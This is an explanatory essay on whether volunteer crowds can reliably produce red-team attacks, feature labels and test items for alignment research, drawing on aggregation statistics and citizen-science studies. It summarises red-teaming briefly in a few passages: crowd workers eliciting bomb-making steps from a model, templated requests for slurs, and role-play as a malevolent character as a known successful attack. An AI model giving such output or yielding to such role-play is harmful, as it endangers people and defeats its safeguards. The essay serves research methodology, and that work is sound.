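# Can volunteer crowds produce reliable red-team data, feature labels and test sets for AI alignment research?

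## What volunteers would be asked to make, and what reliable means

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of it relies on material that people make by hand, such as conversations in which someone tries to get a model to misbehave, short descriptions of what the parts of a model respond to, and test questions with trusted answers.

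In citizen science, unpaid members of the public gather or classify data for scientists. On Zooniverse, an online platform for such projects, volunteers have sorted galaxies by shape and found planets outside our solar system that automated searches missed. Whether volunteers could supply data for alignment research in the same way depends on what researchers ask them to make and what counts as reliable.

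### Three products

Red-teaming a model means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early public collection of 38,961 attacks on models built by the AI company Anthropic. For each attack, a worker first wrote a line on what they planned to try. They then talked with the model, usually for one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. For example, a worker might ask how to build a bomb, receive a list of steps and enter a 4. The conversation and the rating together make one red-team record. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) lists other fields in this dataset, including a harmlessness score that a separate model computed and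 topic tags that crowd workers added afterwards.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. One position in such a list is a neuron. Models appear to hold more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers try to untangle the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large set of directions (fixed mixtures of neurons) such that any one activation is a combination of only a few (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers study as a unit that may respond to one concept. They want features described because a model's written output is an incomplete guide to how the model arrived at it. If some feature were active whenever a model was deceiving its user, a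 monitor could check for it, but only once somebody had worked out what the feature responds to. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in assumptions and test settings make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work.

A feature label is a short description of what makes a feature active. People usually write one by reading the text that activates the feature most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A sensible label would be "questions about what a song means".

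A test item is one question or task in an evaluation, with its answer key or scoring rule. For example, an item might test whether a model goes along with its user's mistakes. The user writes that 17 times 23 is 401 and asks the model to confirm it. The model passes if it replies that the product is 391.

### Agreement, accuracy and fitness for use

People who call such data reliable may mean that contributors gave the same answers (agreement), that the answers match an independent standard of truth (accuracy), or that the data suit the purpose they are used for (fitness for use).

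Agreement is the easiest to measure, since it requires only the contributors' own answers. Ganguli and colleagues had three more workers rate each of 1,000 transcripts, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa. On this statistic, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The attackers and reviewers together reached 0.32. The figure rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. They called this agreement poor to fair. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the bomb instructions work. Checking this requires knowledge of explosives, and the researchers did not know whether their workers had any.

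People could agree on what the BERT neuron responds to and still be wrong. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same unmodified model on sentences from Wikipedia, neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences that open with a date and report an event. On sentences from novels, its top examples had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. For 23 of 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators agreed on whether the ten top sentences shared a pattern (20 yes, 3 no). Yet the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Directions picked at random looked about as meaningful as neurons, with both annotators finding a pattern for 27 of 33.

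So people who saw only the Quora sentences would probably agree on the label about songs. That label is wrong, and it would mislead an engineer who used it to predict when the neuron responds to other text. The annotators seem to have been the researchers themselves, which suggests that more varied sentences might have fixed the problem but better-qualified annotators would not have. A vaguer label would not help either, because almost anyone would accept "important words" for almost any feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses an AI judge, a language model that decides whether a submission meets stated criteria, and the judge's instructions include "important words" in a list of phrases to treat with caution.

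Data can also be accurate but useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. In the paper, *s* is the true criterion for whether a reply is harmful, *J* is the verdict of the person or program judging it, and *D* is the distribution of harmful requests that the rate is supposed to cover. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, a researcher wants the average of *s* over *D* but has the average of *J* over the prompts that were collected. If a worker who knows no chemistry accepts a fake recipe as real, *J* differs from *s* and the data are inaccurate. Even when the judgments are accurate, the prompts may be a poor sample of *D*, or the criterion may be a bad one. For example, if researchers defined harmful behaviour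 as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", raters would agree almost perfectly and apply the rule correctly almost every time, but the resulting rate would be unrelated to safety.

The same records may be fit for one use but not another. In Anthropic's collection, about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some of them filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Anthropic staff knew of successful attacks, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character, that were missing from the released data. Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, but that figure does not measure a determined attacker's chance of success. The data are better suited to comparing the models within the study, because Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned workers to models without telling them which model they had, and the main results held after statistical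 controls for the most prolific workers.

Test items have the same problem. Nobody would dispute the answer key to the multiplication item, but a model may fail it because it is bad at arithmetic, which is not what the writer meant to test. Professionals make this mistake too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from academic AI research. About half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and nearly all had at least one weakness. Fitness for use depends largely on whoever designs the project, and good volunteers cannot ensure it on their own.

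### Judging tasks and creating tasks

*Harnessing Crowds* (Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas, 2009) collected nearly 250 examples of people working together over the web and sorted the tasks into deciding and creating. In a deciding task, many people judge the same item, such as whether a reply is harmful or whether a label fits a set of sentences. One careless answer does little damage if several careful ones outvote it. In a creating task, each person submits something different, such as a new attack or test question. Somebody has to check every submission because there are no other answers to outvote a bad one.

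All three products start with a creating task, and a project can then turn part of the checking into judging tasks. Reviewers can rate a finished attack, and five people can answer a new test question without seeing the answer key. Labels suit this especially well, because a label implies predictions about which examples will activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote labels for 540 features, using 40 strongly activating examples of each. To score each label, a model used it to predict which of 100 further examples activated the feature; half of them did. Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45. If that ratio is typical, volunteers who write labels for free save researchers only about a tenth of the combined cost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* covers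 a newer method that describes a model's internal state in fluent English without human annotators.

Majority voting corrects mistakes only if people make them independently. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to decipher twelve blurred passages. Sixteen workers read each passage alone, and sixteen others read it in turn, each seeing the latest guesses. The researchers took the most common guess for each word. On average, these combined guesses were 62% correct when people worked alone and 65% correct when they saw earlier guesses. But in one passage, which began "Please do not touch anything in this house", early workers settled on "Please do ask". Later workers built on that reading because it made some sense, and after sixteen turns only 30%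 of the words were right. Several people who saw the same passage with no guesses read it almost perfectly.

Keeping people apart may also help when they are asked to create something. The same researchers asked workers to invent names for six fictitious companies. Workers who saw earlier suggestions got slightly higher ratings on average (6.4 against 6.2 out of 10), but for four of the six companies the best-rated name came from somebody working alone, and the names from people working alone varied more in quality. Six companies is a small sample, but in red teaming one new kind of attack can be more useful than a hundred variations on a known one, so variety is probably the priority.

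### Four kinds of contributor

Red-teaming projects have drawn on contracted experts, employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). Their reasons for taking part matter. A volunteer contributes without pay or prizes. A paid crowd worker earns a small fee per task through a platform such as Mechanical Turk. The 324 people who attacked Anthropic's models were crowd workers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. A prize competitor enters an open contest that pays only for successful entries, so entrants bear the risk of failure. Malone and colleagues recommend such contests when the organiser needs just a few good solutions. An expert takes part because of relevant training, whether in chemistry, security or how language models work, and is usually an employee or contractor.

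Expertise is a matter of degree. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. All had a background in computer science and 15 were doctoral students, but one was in high school. Of the 107 datasets and code repositories that the researchers found while recruiting, 15 came from open-source communities and the rest from universities and companies.

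Most of the evidence on AI tasks comes from paid crowd workers and prize competitors. It bears on volunteers only by inference.

One direct check on that inference comes from astronomy. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers a task from Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project in which volunteers look for the small dip in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. They used 1,000 brightness records that volunteers had already examined. The researchers had inserted artificial dips into 250 of these, so they knew the right answers. With suitable incentives, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers, and perhaps faster. But the quality of their work differed significantly depending on whether they were paid per record, per unit of time or per dip marked, even though all three groups earned roughly the same.

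Results from paid workers therefore depend partly on the pay scheme. This may explain the templated insults in Anthropic's data, since crowd workers earn more by finishing more tasks per hour and volunteers do not. Volunteers differ in other ways, too. Some know the subject well and care about it, while others visit once and leave. A planet search also cannot show whether many people would write test questions in their free time.

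### Five conditions

Whether volunteers can do the job comes down to five conditions, which need testing for each product separately.

- There is a checkable answer, meaning a standard that does not depend on the contributors' own opinions. The artificial dips in the planet search served as gold items, which are items with a known answer that a project mixes in to measure how accurate each contributor is. Gold items for harmful replies are harder to make because people dispute the standard. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, who conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events, treat it as an open question who gets to define problematic behaviour.
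- Contributors have enough skill. In a yes-or-no judging task this means, roughly, being right more often than wrong. In a creating task a few capable people may be enough, if somebody can pick out their work.
- Their errors are independent. Malone and colleagues warn that averaging fails when early participants influence later ones, and also when the whole group lacks some relevant perspective. The second problem can arise with no contact between people at all: everyone who saw only the Quora sentences would have mislabelled neuron 221 in the same way.
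- They act in good faith, or the project can cope when they do not. The Schaumburg Flyers, a minor league baseball team near Chicago, once let anyone vote online on decisions normally left to coaches and managers. The season went badly, and many people suspected that fans of rival teams had voted to make it so.
- Checking is affordable. Heinz, the ketchup maker, invited the public to create a commercial and then had to pay for reviewing a flood of entries. Where an expert needs as long to check a test question as to write one, volunteers save the expert nothing.

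Strength on one condition can sometimes make up for weakness on another. A high failure rate among attacks hardly matters if a quick test can identify the ones that succeed. A test item with a wrong answer key is a harder problem, because someone who knows the subject has to work through the item to find the error.

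## Theory: what combining many judgements can repair

An aggregation rule combines several people's judgments of one item into a single answer. The simplest is the majority vote, and the classic argument for it is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Suppose voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the majority of a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows.

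For example, suppose five people independently judge whether a model's reply is harmful, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, since there are ten ways to pick the three. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. Eleven such people would reach 92%.

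If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five people is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. With eleven people, it falls to 25%. This can happen when raters lack expertise. If most people without training in chemistry mistake a fake recipe for a real one, asking more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

A rater's average accuracy can hide this problem. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong about certain kinds of case, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Suppose 80% of replies are straightforward and each rater judges 80% of those correctly, while the other 20% are misleading and each rater judges only 30% of those correctly. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five now reaches 79%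 instead of 84%. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches only 80%, because a very large crowd gets nearly every straightforward reply right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

### Errors that people share

The raters in that example never talk to each other, but their errors are correlated because the same replies mislead all of them. *Jury Theorems* lists several such common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings (such as a noisy or overheated room). Secret voting stops people from copying each other but does not remove these causes.

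A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of the damage:

effective raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if both always fail on the same items. Nine raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6 independent raters. Adding more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for raters who all correlate equally. With *r* at 0.3 the ceiling is 3.3, and a hundred raters come within 0.1 of it. Halving the correlation among the original nine would help more, making them equivalent to 4.1 independent raters.

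*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation that turns this number into the accuracy of the majority:

accuracy of the majority ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / effective raters))

In this formula, *p* is the accuracy of one rater, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. If nine independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 76%, and adding more raters would not raise it above roughly 79%. These figures are approximate because the correlation between pairs of raters does not determine how often three or more of them fail together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated trading signals. In that paper's data, errors correlated at 0.96, and a majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, compared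 with 64.9% if the errors had been independent.

Real judges' errors can be highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from 2024 and 2025 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried 32 models on similar tasks and still got only about two effective votes.

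This matters for any project that wants several AI judges to check its volunteers' work. Human judges seem to do better. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The real figure is probably lower, because the answer key came from the same pool of annotators, so any mistake most of them shared was counted as correct.

A varied group is hard to assemble. In Kohli's data, models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each company was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models. With volunteers, a more direct approach would be to vary the evidence, for instance by showing each person a different sample of the sentences that activate a feature. This would not help if they all lacked the same piece of knowledge.

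### Weighting people by their record

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that every voter is equally likely to be right. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two novices who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone.

A weighted vote fixes this. If errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate on both answers, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The expert's weight is 2.20 and each novice's is 0.41, so six novices would have to agree to overrule the expert. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

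To set the weights, a project must know how accurate each person is, and gold items are the most direct way to measure this. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so somebody who labels 400 items should see 20 gold ones. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. Twenty gold items give only a rough estimate of accuracy, since a person who gets 17 right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The gold items must also come from a large pool, because workers learn to recognise and flag the ones that recur.

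Because such estimates are noisy, using fewer people can improve accuracy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 raters, each with ten gold items. A method that picked raters by estimated skill, with a penalty for uncertain estimates, always chose fewer than ten raters and was more accurate than hiring as many as the budget allowed.

*Increasing trust in new data sources* (Santos-Fernandez, Vercelloni and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on real data. Paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk marked points in 514 underwater photographs of the Great Barrier Reef as hard coral, soft coral, algae, sand or other. Reef scientists had already classified the same points. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, individual answers scored 0.25 at detecting hard coral and a plain majority vote scored 0.49. Methods that used gold images to find the better workers, and counted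 only their votes or gave them more weight, scored above 0.53. Most of the gain therefore came from majority voting. Weighting mattered more for the hard points, where beginners can outvote the few people who know the answer. About 50 gold images were enough to sort workers into levels of skill.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Gold items take expert time to make, and for some questions none exist. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without gold items. Their example was medical records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient and the true answer is unknown.

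The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true answer and one column for each answer the rater might give. For example, rater A might flag 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. Raters B and C might each flag 60% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones. An overall accuracy figure would not show whether a rater's errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms. The calculation then goes back and forth between answers and skill:

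1. Take a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority's.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional ones to fill in the confusion matrices, and count how common each true answer is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is *k* is proportional to how common *k* is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving their answer if *k* were true. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful, and A calls a reply harmless while B and C call it harmful. The product for "harmful" is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072, and for "harmless" it is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0684. Dividing the first by their sum gives a probability of about 10% that the reply is harmful, so the method favours "harmless" even though most raters said "harmful". In the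 next round, the reply counts as about 90% harmless, and the estimated accuracy of B and C falls slightly.

With five possible answers, each full matrix contains 20 separate numbers, too many to estimate from a volunteer who judges a dozen items. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes simpler versions for yes-or-no questions, including one that gives each rater a single accuracy figure. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that small samples also lead the original calculation to estimates of exactly 0 or 1. If an estimate is 0, one vote from that rater can rule out an answer whatever everyone else chose. Their software avoids this by starting from a mild assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

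When its assumptions hold, the Dawid-Skene model recovers more correct answers than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters, with three ratings per item. When the raters' error rates depended on the true answer, the model recovered 88.1% of the answers, while a majority vote and a vote weighted by each rater's overall reliability each recovered 79.4%. When error rates did not depend on the true answer and no rater was hostile, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

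The model assumes that real people err independently, as simulated raters are programmed to do. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it also assumes that each rater's behaviour is constant and depends on an item only through its true answer. It therefore cannot account for items that are unusually hard or misleading. On Kohli's nine AI judges, whose errors were far from independent, the model scored 70.7% and the plain majority 72.0%. Even weights based on the answer key raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on this dataset. The model did slightly better than the majority on one of the other three datasets and no better on the remaining two. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the general point that majority voting is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong.

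A project with no gold items has a worse problem. If somebody swapped "harmful" and "harmless" throughout the results and reversed every rater's matrix to match, the model would fit the votes exactly as well as before, so nobody could tell from the votes alone which version is true. Assuming that raters are usually right settles the matter, but on some questions that assumption is false. If nine people who know no chemistry consistently called a series of fake recipes real and one chemist consistently disagreed, the calculation would rate the nine as accurate and the chemist as someone who misses dangerous recipes. Nine people who coordinated false votes could produce the same result. Peer prediction schemes, which reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, also have no outside standard to check against.

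Gold items can anchor the model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 items with trusted human labels to set the starting values for two AI classifiers' matrices. But the gold items have to include misleading ones. If every gold recipe were an obvious fake, the nine novices would pass the test and keep their high weights.

### Updating after every vote

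Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, mixed gold items into the images its volunteers searched for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015), in *Space Warps*, report that about 37,000 people made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images in eight months. At first, two in five of the images a volunteer saw were gold items, half containing a simulated lens and half in which experts had found no lens. The share fell to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. Volunteers received immediate feedback on each gold item.

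The project's software, the Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP), keeps two numbers for each volunteer. One is the share of simulated lenses that the volunteer has spotted, *L*. The other is the share of empty gold images that the volunteer has correctly passed over, *N*. Every image starts with a probability *p* of 0.0002, since the researchers expected about one lens in 5,000 images. When a volunteer marks a lens, SWAP uses Bayes' theorem to update this probability:

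new probability = L × p / (L × p + (1 − N) × (1 − p))

Suppose a volunteer has marked 90% of the simulated lenses and correctly left 95% of the empty images unmarked. If this person marks a lens in a new image, the probability that the image contains one rises from 0.0002 to 0.9 × 0.0002 / (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.9998), which is 0.0036. That is 18 times the starting probability, but the image still almost certainly contains no lens. The result becomes the starting probability for the next volunteer. If three more people with the same record also mark a lens, the probability rises to 0.06, then 0.54, then 0.955. If all four instead see nothing, it falls below one in ten million.

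The project used these probabilities to decide when to stop asking volunteers about an image. An image counted as a candidate once its probability passed 0.95, and the website stopped showing images whose probability fell below one in ten million. Images typically needed about ten classifications to reach either limit, since most volunteers are less reliable than the ones in the example. A newcomer's two reliability numbers both start at 0.5, so their first answer leaves the image's probability unchanged. SWAP learns to reverse the answers of a volunteer who is always wrong, which makes those answers as useful as correct ones.

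Weighting the votes clearly improved detection. In the first stage, SWAP found about 90% of the simulated lenses at a very low rate of false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with everyone's numbers fixed at 0.75, so that all votes counted equally, the share of lenses found never reached 80%. In a second stage with harder gold items, it never reached 60% with equal votes, while SWAP again found about 90%. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) also applied SWAP to volunteers' judgments of objects that suddenly appear or brighten in the sky.

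SWAP's probabilities were far too confident. If they had been right, fewer than 5% of the images that passed 0.95 would have been false alarms, but Marshall and colleagues estimated that about 85% were. This is probably partly because SWAP treats each vote as independent evidence, even though a spiral arm that looks like an arc can fool many volunteers. The gold items may have made this worse. In the first stage, the empty images included nothing that resembled a lens, so they measured how well volunteers reject easy images but not hard ones.

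A later search, described in *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020), shows that volunteers miss the same things, too. About 6,000 people took part. SWAP gave 90% of the easy simulated lenses a probability above one half, but only a third of the hard ones made the list of promising candidates. More votes of the same kind would probably not have put the other hard ones on the list.

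### When the thing sought is rare

Alignment researchers also often look for rare things, such as the few inputs that contain a particular concept or the few attacks that succeed. Most of the items that even quite accurate raters flag are then false positives.

If 1% of 10,000 inputs contain a concept, 100 inputs have it and 9,900 don't. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of roughly 13% among paid crowd workers. At that rate, one rater per input would yield 100 × 0.87 = 87 true positives and 9,900 × 0.13 = 1,287 false positives. Only 87 of the 1,374 positives, or about 6%, would be real.

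A majority of three is wrong when two or three raters are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 0.046. This gives 95 true positives and 458 false ones, so about five in six positives are still false. Most positives are true only with seven or more raters per input.

| Raters per input | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 1,287 | 6% |
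| 3 | 95 | 458 | 17% |
| 5 | 98 | 177 | 36% |
| 7 | 99 | 71 | 58% |

These figures are a best case because they assume that raters' mistakes are independent. If the false positives come mainly from inputs that look as if they contain the concept, extra raters will make the same mistake and the figures will improve much more slowly.

A stricter rule, which requires all three raters to agree on a positive, leaves 66 true positives and 22 false ones. Three-quarters of the positives are then real, but the rule misses a third of the inputs that have the concept. By Bayes' theorem, a two-to-one vote is weak evidence because one "yes" and one "no" from equally good raters cancel out. That leaves a single "yes", which means only a 6% chance that the input has the concept when the concept is this rare. A majority vote would simply record the input as positive.

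The project can also save labour by collecting further ratings only for inputs that the first rater flags. If one rater looks at all the inputs and two more look only at the 1,374 flagged ones, the three-way agreement rule gives the same expected result with 12,748 ratings instead of 30,000.

Another approach is to show raters more inputs likely to contain the concept. If half the inputs contain it, 87% of one rater's positives are correct. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests oversampling inputs that strongly activate the feature, then correcting the score for the bias this introduces. The correction is essential because a label that does well on a set in which half the examples activate the feature may still produce mostly false positives on ordinary text. The GPT-4.1 labels described earlier were scored on such sets.

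Reviewers' errors distort the attack success rate in red-team data in the same way. If 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed and reviewers err 13% of the time in both directions, they will record 1,374 successes, a rate of almost 14%. A researcher who knew the exact error rate could recover the true 1%. But if the researcher assumed 13% when the real figure was 12%, the corrected success rate would be slightly below zero. When successes are rare, having somebody check every recorded success is safer than correcting the total afterwards.

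### Items seen once and questions without one answer

None of these methods can catch a mistake in an item that only one person has seen, and every new attack, feature label and test question starts out that way. The contributor's past record is some guide, but someone who has written nineteen good test questions can still write a bad one. Having other people judge the item takes labour away from other items, since 10,000 judgements can cover 10,000 items once or 2,000 items five times.

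Averaging also assumes that there is one right answer, which *Jury Theorems* describes as the central philosophical commitment of the approach. There is one right answer to whether a recipe would produce a working explosive, but there may not be one to whether a joke is harmful, and adding more voters does not remove people's real disagreements about harm. Li and colleagues give the example of an item whose answers split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels. A majority vote keeps the first label and discards the other 40% of the answers, even though the pattern of disagreement can recur when researchers ask again.

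The Dawid-Skene model treats disagreement as error. If a minority consistently finds a certain kind of joke offensive, the model estimates high error rates for its members and gives their votes less weight on other items too. A project can avoid this by keeping the full spread of answers or by asking a narrower question. Raters who disagree about whether a reply is harmful may still agree on whether it insults a named group, and a researcher can write gold items for that question.

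## Validation studies: how accurate citizen scientists have been

Two reviews of how volunteers compare with professionals in ecology and environmental science appeared a year apart and leave quite different impressions.

Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, argue that many kinds of project can produce data at least as accurate as professionals' data. They put typical accuracy in identifying species at 70% to 95%, depending on the task. In one study, volunteers correctly identified 82% of easy plant species and 65% of hard ones. In another, they identified the genus of 94% of street trees but the species of only 79%. Seventh-grade pupils identified a crab's species correctly 95% of the time and its sex 80% of the time.

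Professionals make mistakes too, according to the same review. Those in the plant study were right 88% of the time, and experienced observers counting moose from the air in Alaska, under ideal conditions, saw only 68% of the animals known to be there. Kosmala and colleagues therefore hold volunteers to the standard that professionals actually reach, and recommend that projects also measure how much professionals differ from each other.

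Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, are more cautious. They started from 16 known studies and followed citations until they found no new ones, which gave them 63 usable papers from before 2014. They extracted 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' data and reference data from these papers, and set a minimum standard for each of the main statistical measures.

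| Measure | Comparisons | Minimum standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 525 | At least 80% | 55% |
| Significance test | 528 | No significant difference at the 5% level | 62% |
| Correlation | 81 | At least 0.5 | 51% |

Aceves-Bueno and colleagues call these standards relatively low, and volunteers can meet two of them without being accurate. Percentage agreement does not correct for chance. If a plant grows at 5% of sites, a volunteer who writes "absent" everywhere will agree with a botanist 95% of the time. A significance test can miss a real difference when there are few measurements. When the researchers pooled the significance tests from all the studies, they found a difference between volunteers and professionals, but this kind of pooled test shows only that some of the differences were real.

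### Why the reviews differ

Part of the explanation is how scientists write about their own projects. Of the 63 abstracts, 73% described the volunteers' data positively and 13% negatively. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest that scientists who report many comparisons in a paper can point to the tasks that went well. They also note that "reliable" has no agreed meaning, so scientists differ on whether 70% agreement is good enough.

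The reviews also address different questions. Kosmala and colleagues ask what a project can achieve once it has trained its volunteers, collected several answers per item and sent doubtful cases to experts. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues ask how often volunteers' data prove accurate when checked. Their count gives equal weight to tasks that a sensible project would drop after a trial run and tasks that it would keep.

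Only two of the studies in the sample involved more than 1,000 people and most were short, so the results are weak evidence about large online projects. About three-quarters of the studies trained their volunteers, and most set out to test data quality, so their data may also be better than what projects usually produce.

Neither review supports a general accuracy rate that an alignment project could borrow. More usefully, Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend that projects decide what accuracy they need before collecting any data, so that nobody can lower the standard afterwards. Their analysis of the factors associated with accuracy is weaker evidence. Training was associated with 22 percentage points more agreement, but agreement was 13 points lower for repeat participants than for one-time participants, and the whole model explained only a fifth of the variation.

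### Galaxy Zoo

Large online projects give a better idea of what aggregation can do. In Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, volunteers classify galaxies by shape from images. In its first phase, about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, according to *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011). These covered nearly 900,000 galaxies (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, *Galaxy Zoo 1*, 2010), an average of roughly 45 classifications per galaxy.

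An image is closed once enough volunteers have classified it. *Galaxy Zoo* (2018), a paper on images from a computer simulation, gives a minimum of forty volunteers per image. The catalogue records the share of votes for each answer, so astronomers can restrict a study to galaxies on which nearly everyone agreed.

Volunteers did very well on simple questions. *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) compared their answers with three sets of professional galaxy classifications and found more than 90% agreement in most cases. For one set, an astronomer had selected spiral galaxies by eye and recorded which way their arms wound, and the volunteers gave the same direction for 99.6% of them. The researchers re-examined the ten disputed galaxies and attributed every disagreement to an error in the professional catalogue. Someone classifying thousands of images alone will occasionally record the wrong answer, but forty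 people are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same image.

*Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) asked volunteers to make finer distinctions, such as whether a galaxy had a bar or a ring, and these were harder. Volunteers agreed with one expert catalogue on 95% of barred galaxies and 92% of ringed ones, but with a second catalogue on only about 83% of ringed ones. For merging galaxies, the new classifications matched those of the first Galaxy Zoo 63% of the time. These figures cover only galaxies that scored at least 0.8 for the feature, so they leave out those that divided the volunteers.

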